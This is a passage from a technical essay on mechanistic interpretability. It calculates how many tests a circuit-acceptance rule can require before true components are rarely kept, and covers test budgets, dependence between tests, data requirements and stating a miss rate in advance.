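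For someone editing a model, the harms from a false pass and a miss are more balanced. A false pass can lead to an edit that damages other abilities, while a miss can leave the edit incomplete. The editor can also measure whether an edit worked without knowing the mechanism. Makelov and colleagues show that patching a single direction is approximately equivalent to a simple kind of weight edit, so an edit can change a fact by activating a dormant pathway in a layer that never stored that fact. This would explain why Hase and colleagues found that causal tracing did not predict where edits succeed.

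Such a component is a false pass for a researcher explaining how the model works, but it may be useful to someone editing the model. Lamsiyah and colleagues make the same distinction between control and mechanism. The editor still needs to check the consequences of an edit, because changing one fact often doesn't change others that logically follow from it.

In a search for every component behind a harmful behaviour, a single missed backup can defeat the purpose, while a false pass may only require another round of checking. Accepting components that pass any one test finds 19.8 of the 20 on average, compared with 7.6 for the full rule, but it also accepts about 140 irrelevant ones. The resulting list is reasonable for choosing what to study further, but deleting everything on it would be a bad idea, because removing 140 irrelevant parts of the network could do more damage than the behaviour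 itself.

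## How many tests can a rule hold before true components rarely pass?

The rule in the last example had three tests. Many proposed rules have more. Counting them takes some care, because one named requirement can contain several conditions, and some conditions never cause a rejection.

### Counting the tests in triangulation

*Triangulation as an Acceptance Rule for Multilingual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Long, 2025) proposes a rule for accepting circuits in multilingual models. The rule has three requirements: removing the circuit must weaken the behaviour, patching it must transfer the behaviour, and both effects must hold in every language. To apply the rule, a researcher draws many interventions of four kinds and records whether each has the predicted effect.

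| Intervention | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Remove the circuit | The score falls by at least τ_N |
| Patch in activity from a sentence with a different meaning | The score moves the right way by at least τ_S, and the new activity lies within δ of the old |
| Patch in activity from a sentence with the same meaning in another language | The score changes by at most ε |
| Patch only the parts that register surface cues, such as which language it is | The score changes by at most ε |

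The *triangulation score* is the share of interventions that have the predicted effect. Long accepts a circuit if the score reaches a minimum, η, both overall and in each language.

With five languages, this looks like 11 tests: five conditions on single interventions, the overall score and five language scores. But fewer than 11 can cause a rejection on their own. The overall score is an average of the language scores, so it can't fall below η unless one of them does. The rule also averages the results for different kinds of intervention, so a circuit can fail one kind and still be accepted. Suppose the four kinds are equally common and η is 0.7. A circuit that fails every removal but passes everything else scores 0.75, so the rule accepts it. At η = 0.8, the rule rejects the same circuit. Passing removals is therefore required only if η is high enough for the chosen mix of interventions.

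The language scores do form an all-must-pass rule. If a true mechanism reaches the minimum in each of five languages with probability 0.9, independently, it passes in all five with probability 0.59. Some of these failures may come from sampling error. If a mechanism's true score is 0.80 in every language and the minimum is 0.75, then with 100 interventions per language it passes each language 91% of the time and all five 63% of the time. With 400 interventions, it passes all five about 97% of the time.

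Long sets η by testing placebo circuits, either random or optimised to predict surface features, and choosing the value that only a small share of them pass. This controls false passes, at least for placebos of those kinds, but not misses. A circuit with no effect passes every same-meaning patch because it changes nothing, and it may also pass the surface-cue checks. It could therefore score 0.5 in an equal mix of tests, so η has to be well above that, regardless of how true mechanisms score.

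The paper describes experiments on four model families but reports no results, and Long had not revised it by February 2026, so the rule's miss rate is unknown. Long warns that the rule may reject genuine circuits if sentences meant to match differ in ways that affect how the mechanism works.

### Longer lists and the robust core

Mechanistic Validity's *Verdicts*, part of an online framework from 2026, grades claims about mechanisms in five tiers. A claim must meet every condition of a tier to enter it, and its weakest kind of evidence limits how high it can go. The framework has about 27 criteria in all. Reaching the fourth tier, "Triangulated", takes 15 conditions, but five of them depend only on what the researcher writes down, such as a definition or a reference value for comparison. The other ten depend on how the network behaves:

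- removing the mechanism matters, and the effect is large enough to be meaningful
- the mechanism is sufficient, specific to the behaviour, consistent across variations and reliably measured
- different methods agree, different search procedures overlap, the mechanism appears in new settings, and at least two of three predictions succeed

If a true mechanism met each of the ten conditions with probability 0.95, independently, 60% of true mechanisms would reach the tier. At 0.90, only 35% would. Some of the conditions are less strict. Consistency, for example, requires replication across at least two of three kinds of variation. If each replication succeeds with probability 0.8, at least two succeed 90% of the time, but all three succeed only 51% of the time.

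A mechanism can be placed in a low tier without having failed any test. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* places the indirect-object circuit in the second tier, close to the third, while calling it the most thoroughly analysed circuit in the field. It attributes this placement mostly to tests nobody has run or reported, such as whether removing the circuit also damages other tasks. It also lists steering as untested, although Merullo and colleagues steered one of the circuit's heads in 2024.

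*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) includes a checklist with the same property. It lists seven guidelines for a claim to have found a minimal circuit, and the auditor marks a guideline as unmet if the evidence is missing or unclear. Requiring all seven would keep 48% of true circuits if each had an independent 0.9 chance of meeting each guideline. The last guideline asks for stability across random seeds. If that included the seeds used to train a model, a correct circuit could fail because the models themselves differ. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied five language models trained by the same recipe from different seeds. At a strict threshold, some needed two heads to carry the answer to the indirect-object task and others needed three.

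Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict Tier 4* also defines a *robust core*, the components that every independent method finds. A component must again pass every test, but here each test is a whole search method. If three methods each find 80% of the responsible components, the core contains 51% of them when the methods' misses are statistically independent, and between 40% and 80% otherwise.

The framework requires the methods to have different weaknesses, so two versions of patching count as one method. This protects well against false passes, but methods with different weaknesses also tend to miss different components, which makes the core smaller. The framework reports the remaining components separately as a periphery. This is harmless as long as readers don't read the periphery as a list of rejected components.

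In practice, a core can become very small. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) searched for the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small under 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published software. More than half of the combinations produced no circuit because nothing met the threshold. Among the remaining circuits, the median Jaccard index between pairs was 0.04. Two circuits of equal size with that index would share about 8% of their connections.

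Some of this low overlap comes from differences in circuit size. The circuits had between 10 and 10,000 connections, and a circuit of 10 connections inside a circuit of 500 has a Jaccard index of only 0.02. The result also covers only one model and one task. But it shows that adding another defensible analysis to a rule can remove most of what earlier analyses found.

### The budget

Suppose k independent tests each have sensitivity s. The rule keeps a share sᵏ of the responsible components. To keep at least a share T, we need sᵏ ≥ T. Taking logarithms and dividing by ln s, which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

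$$k \le \frac{\ln T}{\ln s}$$

rounded down to a whole number. For s = 0.9 and T = 0.5, this is −0.693 ÷ −0.105 = 6.6, so the rule can hold six tests.

| Sensitivity of each test | Most tests that keep 80% | Most tests that keep half | Tests at which fewer than one in ten survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 22 | 68 | 230 |
| 0.95 | 4 | 13 | 45 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 6 | 22 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 3 | 11 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 1 | 7 |
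| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

A rule with ten tests, like the fourth tier, keeps half of the true mechanisms only if each test has a sensitivity of at least 0.933. Few interpretability tests have a measured sensitivity, so nobody can assume that all ten meet that threshold.

When the tests differ in sensitivity, a test with sensitivity s uses −ln s of a total budget of −ln T, where T is the fraction of true components the rule must keep. Keeping half gives a budget of 0.693. A steering test with a sensitivity of 0.6 uses 0.511 of it, about as much as ten tests with a sensitivity of 0.95, and leaves room for only three of those tests. Without the steering test, the rule could hold 13 of them.

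### How dependence changes the budget

The misses add up to at most k(1 − s), however the tests depend on each other. A rule is therefore certain to keep a share T if

$$k \le \frac{1-T}{1-s}$$

To be certain of keeping at least half of the true components, a rule can hold at most ten tests at a sensitivity of 0.95, five at 0.9, two at 0.8 and one at 0.7. If the tests were independent, it could hold 13, six, three and one, so assuming the worst case lowers the limits only slightly.

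Positive dependence between tests can make a much larger difference. In the beta model described earlier, with a correlation of 0.2 between tests, the number of tests a rule can hold while still passing at least half of the true components rises from three to four at a sensitivity of 0.8, and from six to 15 at 0.9. The figure of 15 depends heavily on the model's assumed shape. If all the tests miss exactly the same components, the number has no limit.

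It can be hard to tell from real data how much the tests depend on each other. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports two tests of 405 sparse autoencoder latents in two small language models. The experimenters chose latents that were most active just before a particular word. In the first test, removing the latent had to hurt the prediction of that word more than other predictions. In the second, they switched the latent on where it was normally silent. 45% of the latents passed the removal test, 65% passed the activation test, and 70% passed at least one, so 45 + 65 − 70 = 40% passed both. If the tests were independent, 29% would be expected to pass both.

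Latents that have nothing to do with their word fail both tests, and this agreement can make the tests look strongly positively dependent. If only the latents that passed at least one test are responsible, removal finds 64% of them, activation finds 93%, and 57% pass both, slightly below the 60% that independence predicts. This calculation understates the dependence because it leaves out any responsible latent that both tests missed. The same results are therefore compatible with a generous test budget or an ordinary one, depending on which latents are responsible.

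### How much more data a longer rule needs

For a share T of true components to pass all k independent tests, each test needs a sensitivity of T^(1/k). For 80% to pass, each test needs a sensitivity of 0.928 with three tests, 0.956 with five and 0.978 with ten.

Suppose each test asks whether an effect is above zero at the one-sided 5% level. The estimate then has to exceed zero by 1.645 standard errors. With a true average effect of μ, a standard deviation of σ from prompt to prompt and n prompts,

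$$\text{power} = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu\sqrt{n}}{\sigma} - 1.645\right)$$

μ√n/σ must be 1.645 + 0.842 = 2.487 for a power of 0.80, and 1.645 + 1.463 = 3.108 for a power of 0.928. The required n is proportional to the square of μ√n/σ, so each of the three tests needs (3.108/2.487)² = 1.56 times as much data as a test designed for 80% power.

| Tests | Sensitivity each needs to keep 80% overall | Data per test, if the effect must be above zero | Data per test, if the estimate must exceed a fixed minimum |
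|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.894 | 1.4 times | 2.2 times |
| 3 | 0.928 | 1.6 times | 3.0 times |
| 5 | 0.956 | 1.8 times | 4.1 times |
| 10 | 0.978 | 2.2 times | 5.7 times |

The last column applies when the researcher compares the estimate with a threshold, such as 0.36 logits, without a significance test. Both sums then omit the 1.645, so the same gain in power requires increasing the data by a larger factor.

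The multiples in the table are for each test. In total, three significance tests on separate prompts need 4.7 times as much data as one test, and ten need about 22 times as much. Drug trials avoid part of this increase because one group of patients can supply every outcome. For an effect of half a standard deviation, *Which endpoints should be applied in interventional trials?* gives 64 patients per group when a drug must succeed on one outcome and 83, or 1.3 times as many, when it must succeed on two. This multiple is slightly below the table's because the trial uses a stricter significance level. Even so, the FDA advises researchers to think carefully before requiring success on more than two outcomes, because of the loss of power.

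These calculations assume that every component has the effect the researcher planned for. If three tests together keep 80% of components with that effect, they keep only 10% of those with half the effect, because each test's power drops from 0.928 to 0.46. Keeping 80% of the weaker components would take four times as much data. Researchers who guarantee a miss rate for a rule therefore have to state the smallest effect the guarantee covers.

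### Where more data stops helping

If one test structurally misses 25% of the responsible components, a rule that includes it can keep at most 75% of them, apart from the occasional one that passes by chance. Suppose a rule requires three independent tests, one of which has these structural misses, and each test has a power of 0.80 for the components it can detect. The rule keeps 0.75 × 0.80³, or 38%. Doubling the data raises this to 68%, and quadrupling it raises it to 75%, after which more data doesn't help.

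The share of responsible components that can pass the rule can be much lower when several tests have structural misses. If each of the three tests structurally misses 25% of the responsible components, 75% can pass when the tests all miss the same components, 42% when the misses are independent, and only 25% when no component is missed by more than one test.

He and colleagues prove a more general version of this limit. They measure how far a network is from the nearest one for which the claim would be false by how differently the two would behave in the experiment. If that distance is zero, the two networks behave identically in the experiment, and a valid test with a 5% error rate supports the claim at most 5% of the time, at any sample size. If the distance is above zero, enough data will settle the claim, but the amount needed rises steeply near the threshold. In their audits of circuits,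 halving the gap between the best set of components and the threshold meant that certifying the claim took about four times as much data.

They also give an example in which a new measurement helps where more data would not. Two small networks, one with feedback and one without, produce identical outputs for every input at the moment of measurement, so no number of trials that record only the output can distinguish them. Recording a single internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 for the right network after about 17 trials. Similarly, a researcher facing self-repair learns more by ablating the backups along with the head than by ablating the head alone on another thousand prompts.

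### The price of lower thresholds

A researcher who can't collect more data could accept weaker evidence in each test. Suppose each test has 80% power at the 5% significance level, and the researcher raises that level until the whole rule keeps 80% of the responsible components. The table shows what happens to 980 components with no effect in any test, if the tests are independent.

| Tests | Chance that each test passes a component with no effect | Components with no effect that pass every test |
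|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 49 |
| 2 | 11% | 11.5 |
| 3 | 15% | 3.5 |
| 5 | 22% | 0.5 |
| 10 | 32% | 0.01 |

Ten lenient tests keep as many responsible components as one strict test and, as the last column shows, let through almost no irrelevant ones. But the middle column shows that a component with strong effects in nine tests and none in the tenth still passes the rule 32% of the time. Passing ten tests at this level is therefore very little evidence for any particular one of the ten effects.

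With three tests, loosening each test's significance level from 5% to 15% raises the share of responsible components kept from 51% to 80%, but it also raises the number of accepted components with no effect from about 0.1 to 3.5. That many errors may be acceptable in a list of components that take part in a behaviour, but less so in a claim that each one is necessary, sufficient and steerable.

Lowering a fixed minimum can also recover some structural misses. The head from the earlier example, whose ablation causes a 0.32-logit drop, fails at a threshold of 0.36 no matter how much data there is. With 100 prompts, it would almost always pass at 0.25, but so would a general-purpose component whose ablation causes the same drop for an unrelated reason. No threshold above zero helps a component in a complete OR arrangement.

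### Stating a miss rate in advance

A researcher can estimate a rule's miss rate before using it:

1. **Define what the rule must find.** Name the claim, the smallest effect that matters and the kinds of component covered. Say whether backups count as responsible.
2. **Count the conditions that can reject a component.** Include every language, seed, replacement value and ranking cut. Separate the conditions that a component must meet from those that only enter an average or allow some failures.
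3. **Run every test on planted components, as described earlier.** Use enough prompts to separate sampling misses from structural ones.
4. **Calculate the joint sensitivity.** Multiply the share of known components that *can* pass every test by the chance that such a component *does* pass with the planned number of prompts.
5. **Record the estimate and its range before testing the real candidates.** State also what a failure will mean.

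The third step can show that a test isn't ready for use. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* reports a check of the removal test on directions chosen for their influence on a word's logit. In one of the two models, the test found 90% of these directions. In the other, removing them often had the wrong relative effect, so the check could not validate the test. In the first model, the test supported 40% of the latents under study. If the chosen directions were typical, about 44% of the latents would have the proposed role (0.40 ÷ 0.90). The true share could be higher, because directions chosen for strong influence are probably easier to detect than ordinary latents.

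Eftekharizadeh offers a useful model for the last step. The study used one set of questions to build each test, a second to settle the remaining choices and a third for a single final analysis. It did not allow a test that failed on the third set to be replaced. If researchers could replace failed tests, the stated miss rate and false-pass rate would apply to a rule they no longer use.

Some evidence suggests that such forecasts can be accurate. He and colleagues registered 223 claims about circuits in seven language models, along with the number of interventions they expected each to need. They certified 220 of the claims, and 89% of the intervention counts fell within the registered range. They forecast the number of interventions rather than how often true components would be missed, but both depend on how far an effect lies from its threshold.

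To see the whole calculation, suppose a researcher plants 60 components and tests them by ablation, patching and steering. With a very large number of prompts, 15 still fail ablation and six still fail steering, including three that fail both. That makes 18 structural misses, so 42 of the 60 can pass, a ceiling of 70%. With the number of prompts planned for the real study, each test has a power of 0.928 for the components it can detect, and each uses fresh prompts. The expected joint sensitivity is

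$$0.70 \times 0.928^3 = 0.56$$

The expected miss rate is therefore 44%. Of that, 30 points are structural and 14 come from having too few prompts. With only 60 planted components, the 95% confidence interval for the ceiling is about 57% to 80%, which gives a miss rate between 36% and 54%.

If each test checks whether an effect is above zero, doubling the number of prompts would lower the expected miss rate to 31%, and no amount of data would bring it below 30%. If ablating suspected backups together recovered 12 of the 18 structural misses, the rate would fall to 28% with the prompts already planned.
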